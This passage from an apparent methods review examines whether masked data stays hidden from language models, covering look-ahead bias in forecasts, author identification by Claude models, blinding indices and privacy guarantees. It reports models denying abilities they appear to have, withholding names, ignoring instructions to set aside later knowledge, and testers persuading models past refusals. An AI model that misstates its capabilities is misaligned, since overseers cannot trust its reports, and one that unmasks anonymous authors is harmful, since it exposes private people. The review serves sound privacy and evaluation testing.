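| Correct predictions with real names | 36 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Correct predictions with codes | 31 of 48 | 29 of 48 |

The codes failed to hide the companies. No company appeared more than eight times among the 96 places in the tasks, so always guessing the same company would be right at most about 8% of the time.

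DeepSeek also recalled much of the information it needed. In 24 of the 48 tasks, it recalled both companies' future revenue correctly in all five attempts, and it could have compared those figures with the previous year's in the filings. If it had got those 24 tasks right and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 36. It scored 29 with or without the names, so it probably left much of that information unused.

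That estimate is rough. An error of 5% in revenue can hide which company grew faster, because their growth rates sometimes differed by only a few percentage points. Ye also deliberately included tasks in which past growth suggested the wrong company, so guesses on the other 24 may have been right less than half the time. Both models ran with their reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons first might use more of its memory.

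Contrary to Ye's expectation, neither model spent more of its search on the company whose future it recalled better, and DeepSeek spent less. This may be because DeepSeek could already recall information about that company, but Ye could not confirm this.

Future information did affect the models' choices when it was in the prompt. Ye kept the company names coded, gave the models the true future revenue of one of the two companies, and compared their choices depending on which company's revenue they saw. The final choice moved towards the company whose revenue was given in 17 tasks, moved away from it in 4, and did not change in the other 27. A fact in the prompt may therefore influence an answer even when a similar fact from training would not.

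### Forecasting from a month the model can name

In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found another case of a model seeing through masked data and tested whether it had affected their forecasts. Their system, ConsumerSim, uses GPT-6 Luna to simulate households answering the University of Michigan's consumer-confidence survey, then uses the answers to forecast the survey's index.

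Given the date, Luna can reproduce past values of the index almost exactly. Lin and colleagues therefore showed each household two undated summaries of economic figures and news, and asked which implied a better outlook. To check whether removing the dates hid the month, they gave Luna the summary for each of 147 months and asked for the date. It named the exact month in 81% of queries, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. Its estimates of the index were off by about 2.2 points on average.

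#### Looking for copied mistakes

Lin and colleagues reasoned that a forecast based on memory should repeat the memory's mistakes. Suppose the index rises from 70 to 72, but Luna remembers the new value as 75. A forecast copied from that memory would predict a rise of 5 points and so include the 3-point error. They tested for this with a regression:

Predicted change = *a* + *b* × actual change + *c* × recall error

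The value of *c* would be 1 if the forecasts copied Luna's memory and 0 if they didn't use it. The estimate was −0.13 (standard error 0.12), with a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.11, so there was no sign that the forecasts repeated Luna's mistakes.

The test works only when Luna recalls the index incorrectly. If the recalled value is accurate, there is no error to copy into the answer, and using recall would look the same as forecasting well. ConsumerSim also makes most households keep their previous answers, which damps any change, so *c* would be below 1 even if Luna relied heavily on memory.

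#### Comparing remembered and forgotten months

If memory improved the forecasts, ConsumerSim should do best in the months whose index Luna remembers. Lin and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that repeats last month's value. They counted a month as remembered if Luna's estimate of the index was within one point. The errors are in index points:

| Months | Number | Error of the simple rule | Error of ConsumerSim |
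|---|---|---|---|
| All remembered | 67 | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| All not remembered | 80 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Largest moves, remembered | 17 | 6.18 | 6.02 |
| Largest moves, not remembered | 32 | 6.89 | 5.25 |

ConsumerSim beat the simple rule only in the months that Luna didn't recall, the opposite of what would happen if recall were helping it. But 35 of the 67 recalled months were among those in which the index moved least. The simple rule was off by only about one point in those months, so ConsumerSim had little room to improve on it. Calm months probably also count as recalled more easily, because a rough estimate of the index that season would be close enough.

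The comparison among the largest moves is fairer and points the same way, but it rests on 17 remembered months.

Both tests also check only for memory of the index's values. A model that recognises March 2020 could use hindsight to predict the collapse in confidence without having memorised the figure. ConsumerSim's advantage was widest in March and April 2020. This may be because the news was unusually informative in those months, but neither test rules out hindsight.

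Memory is less likely to affect Lin and colleagues' results in a separate survey of 1,034 American adults, who answered three times between September and November 2026. Luna misdated August and September 2026 by four months, which suggests that its training data ends before the survey began. But the survey covers how individuals changed their minds over eight weeks, so it can't show whether hindsight improved the forecasts for 2020.

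### Testing whether forecasts improve with recall

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first posted in December 2025, describes a more general test of whether a model forecasts better in the cases it has memorized. The test requires a separate measure of memorization for each case.

To get that measure, the paper asks Llama 3.3 70B whether a named company's shares rose or fell on a certain day. The prompt includes no news, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The recall score is

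Recall = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives that answer. A score near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a score near 0 means that it says it doesn't know. For the day after Kodak announced a large government loan in July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

A model could commit to the wrong direction, so the paper also checks whether the recalled direction predicts returns. It does, but only on company-days with above-median recall scores. This shows the model remembers some outcomes, but not that it uses them when reading the news.

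#### The regression

To test for use, the paper has the same model rate about 91,000 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's shares. It then fits

Next-day return = *b*₁ × Rating + *b*₂ × Recall + *b*₃ × (Rating × Recall) + other terms

A rating one step higher goes with a return that is higher by *b*₁ + *b*₃ × Recall. The paper estimates *b*₁ at 0.141 and *b*₃ at 0.162, in percentage points, so the return is about 0.14 points higher per step when the model's recall score is 0 and 0.30 points higher when it is 1.

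A rating based only on the headline should predict returns equally well whether or not the model remembers the day. A positive *b*₃ therefore suggests that the model's memory of the outcome influenced the rating. The paper also reports a positive coefficient, though only just significant, in a second task, predicting companies' investment from their earnings calls.

This reading assumes that recall isn't a proxy for something else, such as volatility. Average recall was highest in 2020, when share prices swung widely. News moves share prices further in a volatile market, so a rating might have been associated with larger price moves in 2020 even if the model remembered nothing. The regression adjusts for differences in average returns between companies and dates, but not for differences in how strongly shares react to news.

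In the paper's figures for 2024, after the model's cutoff, a rating one step higher went with a return 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.30 points for fully remembered days before the cutoff. Memory can't explain the 2024 figure, so the link between ratings and returns must also vary for other reasons, which is a serious concern.

The paper treats 2024 as a check because *b*₃ was no longer significant. But every recall score that year was below 0.0001, so there was almost no variation to test. In the investment task, equally small scores still predicted companies' spending after the cutoff, although the model couldn't have learned the outcomes. These scores may reflect the type of company.

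#### Why a zero doesn't clear the model

The paper describes a forecast as the part of the outcome that anyone could have predicted, plus a share *x* of the surprise that the model remembers. If *V* is the variance of the predictable part and *S* is the variance of the surprise, the slope of the outcome on the forecast is

Slope = (*V* + *xS*) / (*V* + *x*²*S*)

When *V* and *S* are equal, the slope is 1 with no leakage, 1.2 when half the surprise leaks, and 1 again when all of it leaks and the forecast repeats the outcome. The paper therefore has to assume that the slope rises with recall over the range it studies. If the slope doesn't rise, *b*₃ could be zero or negative even for a badly contaminated forecast.

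The paper argues that masking company names wouldn't remove the bias, but it names the companies throughout, so it doesn't test this. A researcher could test it by measuring recall with the real names, having the model rate masked headlines, and checking whether *b*₃ falls. If it fell to about zero and the estimate was precise, that would be good evidence that the mask had stopped the model from using its memory.

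### Changing only the date

The tests in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, January 2026) don't require measuring what a model remembers. Eliseev and Seleznev gave three open-weight models the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation as of a past date, and asked them to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One prompt gave the true date, such as May 2005, while the other gave the same figures but claimed that it was February 2030. Both prompts included an instruction to ignore everything the model knew from after May 2002, apart from the figures supplied.

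A model that obeys its instructions should make the same forecast whichever date it sees. Eliseev and Seleznev ran each prompt 100 times for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Repeating the prompts let them separate the effect of changing the date from ordinary variation between runs, which Cuccarese's cancer comparisons did not allow.

All three models failed for all three indicators. Their forecasts under the true and fake dates differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the 2020 pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures, every model gave lower forecasts under the true date than under the fake one. The models also failed a second version of the test, in which they had to ignore anything they knew from after the forecast date, as in an ordinary historical test.

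The result shows that a date can change a forecast, but it could do this without the model remembering the outcome. An economist in November 2008 already knew that banks were failing. A model that uses this knowledge violates the first version's instruction, which rules out anything learned after November 2005, but it isn't using hindsight. Eliseev and Seleznev use the term "context bias" for the advantage of knowing what was happening at the time. Once a model has failed the first version, their tests can't separate context bias from look-ahead bias.

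Dates also affect some models' answers for reasons unrelated to recognition. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, even when the dates were all in the future. Large differences remained when Eliseev and Seleznev kept the month of the true date but changed the year to 2030.

For masked data, a pass would be harder to interpret than a failure, because a model that recognised November 2008 from the figures alone could use the same memory under both dates and produce matching forecasts. This is unlikely to happen often with three rounded figures, but Luna could date Lin and colleagues' much richer summaries without being given a date.

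### What would show that a broken mask did no harm

If researchers find that a model can identify the subjects, they would have to show that its answers don't depend on what it learned about them in training. Failing to find an effect of that knowledge isn't enough, because the test may be too weak to detect one.

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. Six of seven modern models did better than a model trained only on earlier text, so they evidently remembered something. But when the models read central-bank documents to help forecast growth, memory had no clear benefit. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect a benefit only if memory cut the forecast error by about 9–13%. The estimated effects were a few percent, so the test could easily have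 missed a modest benefit.

On the growth question, a model's memory score should be compared with that of a model that mostly couldn't have known the answers, rather than with 0.5, the average expected from pure guessing. Such models scored as high as 0.64 because their habits about dates happened to match the outcomes.

Some popular measures of memory don't track it. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) examines membership inference, which uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether it was trained on a text. After adjustment for general differences between the models, the scores did no better than chance at identifying which models had seen a given date, though they had seemed to work before the adjustment. Finding no link between such a score and a model's forecasts therefore wouldn't be evidence of whether the model used its memory.

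With a sound measure of recognition, researchers can compare remembered and forgotten cases that are equally hard to predict. They can also compare models with different training cutoffs, as *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) did with forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. On 93 trials whose outcomes Claude could have seen in training but GPT-5.5 could not, Claude scored only 0.01 higher than GPT-5.5. On 43 trials whose outcomes neither could have seen, Claude scored 0.24 higher. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain Claude's lead. The evidence is thin, because only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped early, and Claude may not have seen every outcome from before its cutoff.

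A null result is more convincing if the same test can detect a known leak. Researchers could put the true outcome into some of the prompts, much as Ye did with future revenue, and check that the test detects the effect. Since models may respond more to a fact in the prompt than to one learned in training, researchers should also try weaker hints.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the data so that the correct answer changes, as Zhang and Li did with their gene files. A model that consistently gives the answer supported by the altered data is basing its answers on that data, even if it can identify whose data it is.

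Altering the data works only when the data determine the answer. A company's past accounts don't determine next year's share price, so altering them doesn't create a new correct forecast. For forecasts, researchers need outcomes from after the model's training cutoff. They need enough of these to avoid the uncertainty that remained when Wu and colleagues compared earnings calls from before and after the cutoff.

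## How to test whether a mask has held

In several of the studies described so far, nobody asked the model whose data it was reading. Asking takes a few minutes, but a badly designed test can make it seem that a mask has held when it hasn't.

### Setting up the attack

The attacker should get exactly what the analyst gets, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' test on Chinese shares. That includes any background text, column headings, tool results and web search. A test on short extracts could miss a leak in the full documents. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words.

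The attacker should also get no extra information. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quote the account holder's email address when it attributed a text the account holder had written. They ran nearly all their later tests through an API, a direct connection to the model that doesn't pass on account details.

The attackers should include the analyst model itself and the strongest other models available. Some models can be set to reason more or less before they answer, and this setting can affect the result. At low effort, Fable named 8% of the Reddit users it said it knew a little, and at maximum effort it named 38%. Among users it said it knew very well, it named about 90% at every setting.

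The wording of the question can matter as much. In a related task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas. It was right 85% of the time when Desai and colleagues simply asked, and 97% of the time when they defined the terms and asked for evidence before the verdict.

If the test offers a list of candidates, the wrong ones should be as plausible as the right one. In Dehkordi and colleagues' test, for example, all four companies came from the same sector. The sample should also include the best-known subjects. Fable named the author in all five of its attempts for 93% of comments by the Reddit users most familiar to it, but for only 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users. A sample of mostly obscure subjects would produce a low average recognition rate even if the mask failed for every famous one. A tester can avoid this by asking the model in a separate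 session to rate its familiarity with each name, then reporting a recognition rate for each level of familiarity.

One attempt per item isn't enough, because a model can answer the same input differently from one attempt to the next. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model named its author, Järviniemi, in about half of the attempts on the same input. Fable's accuracy on Reddit comments stayed between 29.9% and 31.1% across five runs, but it was right at least once for 37% of the comments. Each run therefore missed some comments that Fable got right in another.

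### Scoring the guesses

Two measures cover most tests. Top-*k* accuracy gives the attacker credit if the true answer is anywhere among its *k* best guesses:

Top-*k* accuracy = items with the true answer among the first *k* guesses / all items

Precision at a confidence level *c* counts only the answers that the attacker was at least that sure of:

Precision at *c* = correct answers with confidence of *c* or more / all answers with confidence of *c* or more

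Suppose an attacker reads 200 masked reports, each about one of 300 companies. Its first guess is right for 12 reports, a top-1 accuracy of 6%, and its first five guesses include the right company for 30, a top-5 accuracy of 15%. Random guessing would score 0.3% and 1.7%. If the attacker was at least 80% confident in ten of its first guesses and nine of those were right, its precision at 80% is 90%. The mask hides the company in most reports, but the attacker's confidence can be used to pick out most of the reports it identified correctly.

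Fable named the right author for 27% of the recent public texts it was given. It reported at least 25% confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, so that quarter contained about four-fifths of its correct answers.

Fable's stated confidence was clearly too low, since answers it rated at 25% or more were usually correct. Other models' stated confidence is too high. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did very poorly in every part of the test but reported the highest average confidence. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable. A tester therefore has to check each model's stated confidence against its results before relying on that confidence.

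### Blinding indices from clinical trials

Sometimes the hidden fact has only two possible values, such as drug or placebo, or human or machine author. Clinical researchers have measures for this case, which they calculate by asking people which treatment they think a patient received. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most randomised trials don't measure the quality of blinding at all. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three ways of doing so:

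- Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group, including those who answer "don't know". Each group has its own index, and 0 means perfect blinding.
- Simple index = share of the treated group who guess "treatment" − share of the control group who guess "treatment", leaving out anyone who doesn't guess. Again, 0 is perfect.
- James index = [1 + *D* + (1 − *D*)*K*] / 2, where *D* is the share of all answers that are "don't know". *K* compares the guesses with chance. It is −1 if every guess is right and 0 if the guesses are no better than chance. Here 1 is perfect.

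An acupuncture trial in China shows why one group's answers aren't enough. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that they had, so their Bang index was 1, the worst possible. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also guessed that theirs was real. The Simple index was 42/42 − 19/21, or about 0.10, so the patients' guesses had little to do with which treatment they received. Likewise, an evaluator that labels every essay as machine-written would be right about all the machine-written essays without being able to tell them from human-written ones.

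The indices disagree most when many answers are "don't know". Suppose an evaluator reads 100 essays by people and 100 by a model. In each group it identifies 15 correctly, gets none wrong and answers "don't know" for the other 85. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give the results for these counts:

| Index | Result | Perfect blinding | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0.85 | 1 | Successful |
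| Bang | 0.15 in each group | 0 | Successful |
| Simple | 1 | 0 | Complete failure |

The Simple index reaches its worst value because every guess was right. The other two indices count "don't know" in favour of the mask. That is reasonable if the answer reflects real uncertainty, but a model may give it by default.

Requiring an answer for every essay would show whether the evaluator had recognised the other 85 in each group. If it had no idea about them, it would get about half right by luck, and the Simple index would fall to about 0.15. If it had recognised them all, the index would stay at 1.

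### What a low rate proves

Suppose an attacker identifies 3 of 200 masked records, a rate of 1.5%. A slightly luckier attacker with the same ability might have identified six or seven. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is about 4.3%, because at that true rate an attacker would identify three or fewer records only 2.5% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out a rate nearly three times the one observed.

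A test with no successes has a limit too. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 200 trials and no successes, the true rate could still be 1.5%, which would mean 150 recognisable records in a dataset of 10,000. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. (With the stricter 2.5% used for the first example, the rule becomes about 3.7/*n*.) If the test has only a few candidates, the limit should be compared with the matched baseline, since some successes will be lucky guesses.

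These limits assume that the items are a random sample and that each one is a separate test, which is often untrue. One of Desai and colleagues' collections has 398 private peer reviews but only six reviewers. Fable identified the reviewer in 56% of the reviews, but its average across the six people was 49%, because it did better on some of those who had contributed more. The sample size for predicting how well it would recognise a seventh reviewer is closer to six than to 398.

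The limit also applies only to the attacker and prompt that the tester used. If a weak model failed ten thousand times, the tester would have a very tight limit on what that model can do, but would learn almost nothing about a stronger one.

### Why a denial isn't evidence of blindness

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from writing she had never published. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, her article in The Argument, describes a test using 125 words from a draft about a Ukrainian television series. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier.

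To rule out a leak from her account, Piper used a private mode with the memory feature off, had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer, and got the same result through the API. These precautions were useful because account settings can change the answer. One of her readers at first got the wrong names, mostly those of writers listed in the reader's Claude settings. After deleting the list, the reader got Piper's name every time.

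Others soon had similar results. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle gave Claude the opening chapter of an unpublished science fiction novel, and it needed 1,132 words to name her. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers repeated the test with part of his 2019 book. His result is weaker evidence because the book may have been in Claude's training data.

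Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. For one friend, it guessed Piper and another member of the same private chat group. So a wrong answer can still show that a mask has leaked information, in this case about the author's social circle.

#### What changed with Opus 4.8

After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, some people who had tried these tests reported that it refused much more often or guessed wrongly. One person, whom Opus 4.7 had named repeatedly, never got a correct answer from Opus 4.8. Another needed four rounds of persuasion before Opus 4.8 would guess, and its first twenty guesses were all wrong. Opus 4.7 answered the same prompt correctly without persuasion. But Opus 4.8 had earlier named this second writer from 500 words of a different text.

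There are at least three possible explanations:

- Trained reluctance. Anthropic may have trained the model not to identify people, for privacy reasons, while the ability remained. Opus 4.8 reportedly insisted that it was incapable of the task, and some users thought its wrong guesses were suspiciously close to the truth.
- Lost ability. A change in training may have weakened the skill as a side effect. Users pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on some unrelated tests.
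- Inconsistent prompting. Opus 4.7 didn't succeed every time either. If a model names someone half the time, three failures in a row will happen one time in eight.

In these informal tests, the writers chose their own passages, made only a few attempts and mostly reported striking results, so their accounts can't show which explanation is right. Desai and colleagues' results clearly show that later Claude models can do the task, but not what happened with Opus 4.8.

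A mask is hard to test because a model that can identify someone may give the same answer as one that can't. It may withhold the name or even deny knowing the person. Opus 4.7 told one user that it didn't know who they were, but in another chat it named them from two short paragraphs. In the interview experiments, agents also withheld names that had appeared in their search results.

#### Getting past a refusal

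A model's refusal rate can depend on how the tester accesses it. Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API. Missing answers make the recognition rate uncertain. If Fable were right for 31% of the comments it answered, then with 323 missing answers its rate over all 1,258 could be anywhere from 23%, if it could have identified none of the others, to 49%, if it could have identified them all. With 14 missing answers, the range would be only 31% to 32%.

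A tester should report refusals separately and never count them as proof that the mask worked. It also helps to include some items that the model can certainly identify, such as an unmasked record or a passage from a famous novel. If the model claims not to recognise those either, the test has failed and can't show whether the mask worked.

Asking the model to choose from a list can reveal knowledge that an open question does not. Järviniemi found that Claude could easily pick him out of a list of about 20 Finns, though it named him only about half the time without the list.

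The reasons a model gives for its guess are unreliable. When Claude named Piper from her film review, the reason it gave was that effective altruists, whose movement she has written about, famously love the film. Piper doubts this and thinks Claude made up its explanations afterwards. The tester should score only whether the name is correct and treat the explanation as, at most, a hint about which details to mask next.

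### Guarantees instead of tests

A test can only report that particular attackers failed. Privacy researchers have also developed mathematical guarantees that hold whichever model reads the data.

The older test is *k*-anonymity. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others. People usually achieve this by binning, such as giving age bands instead of ages. The National Health Service sets *k* at five for strong anonymisation of the data it publishes, according to *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO. Someone who knows a patient's age band, sex and district can then narrow the search to no fewer than five records.

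The guarantee covers only the columns that the publisher treated as quasi-identifiers. It does not protect against a reader with unlimited outside knowledge, who might know the exact date of an operation recorded in another column. It can also fail without anyone finding the right row. If all five patients in the group have diabetes, the reader learns that this patient has it.

As the ICO notes, *k*-anonymity works poorly for data with many variables. It would also defeat the purpose of many masks for language models, because an analyst can't rank 500 companies if each has the same figures as four others.

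Differential privacy makes a promise that doesn't depend on what the reader knows. A program that answers questions about a dataset adds random noise to its answers, so that they would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any set of possible outputs,

*P*(output with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(output without it)

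and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the promise. When ε is 1, the output can change a reader's odds that the person is in the data by a factor of at most 2.7. A reader who thought the chance was 50% could end up at 73% at most, even if they knew every other record. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148, and 50% could become more than 99%. A claim that data is differentially private therefore means little without the value of ε.

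The guarantee limits what a reader can learn from one person's inclusion, but not what the reader can infer from general patterns. If a study finds that nearly everyone in a job earns about the same salary, a reader can estimate the salary of someone in that job who wasn't in the study. The guarantee also suits averages and totals much better than individual records. An analyst who has to judge each record needs the details that the noise would blur, as the experiments with random word replacement showed.

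Neither guarantee hides a dataset's domain or the hypothesis behind it. Both protect individual records, but all the records share the same domain. If every row of a table describes a patient with colorectal cancer, the table is still about colorectal cancer after the rows are merged into groups of five. Differential privacy is meant to let researchers publish their general findings. Removing one patient from a diet trial doesn't change what the trial was about, so an output can reveal the hypothesis completely and still be differentially private. Someone who wants to hide a domain or a hypothesis therefore has to rely on testing.

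### The motivated intruder

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to test their data by imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in it. The intruder may be an outsider or someone with permission to see the data. They can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can question people who might know more. The ICO now includes AI chatbots in its list of likely tools. Organisations can run the test themselves or hire outside testers, who may know of sources that staff have overlooked.

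The law allows some risk of identification, as long as it is "sufficiently remote" given the cost, time and technology needed. The ICO also says that an educated guess isn't a breach of data protection, even if it's right, because the intruder needs some certainty that the data is about one person and not another.

That privacy standard is too lenient for blind judging, because an evaluator that thinks an essay is probably its own may favour it without being sure. In other ways it is stricter than blinding requires. A patient's colleague might recognise an unnamed record of sick leave because they know who has been away, but a language model that has never heard of the patient wouldn't. A mask can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so people who need both privacy and blindness should run both tests.

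### Why a pass expires

A mask that worked last year may fail today even if the data hasn't changed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5. On the same Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 named 17% of the authors and Fable 5.2 named 31%. A result from Opus 5.5 alone would have been badly out of date within two months.

New public information can have the same effect. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that compiled yearly statistics about people in one of its programmes. The authority judged the figures anonymous and released them for three years, but withheld them in the fourth because fewer people were taking part, a high-profile event had given outsiders a reason to identify participants, and news coverage had made that easier. Similarly, a masked table from an unpublished experiment may be safe from recall until the paper comes out and the next model is trained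 on it.

The ICO recommends a new assessment when new attacks or datasets appear, before new recipients get access, and when the purpose of the data changes. If the analyst is a language model, a change to the model, its tools or the background text in its prompt should also trigger a new assessment. Retesting takes little work if the tester has kept the masked items, the prompts and the answer key. The key should stay private, because a model trained on it could remember the answers and appear to be a skilled attacker.

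A mask that passed a test may fail against a newer model, and how much that matters depends on the mask's purpose. Anyone who has a copy of a published interview can try again with every new model, so a privacy mask has to withstand future models too. A mask for blind judging only has to work while the judge is reading. If a model couldn't identify a company when it scored the company's report in 2025, that score is still blind even if a stronger model can identify the company in 2026. But anyone who repeats the analysis with the stronger model has to test the mask again first.
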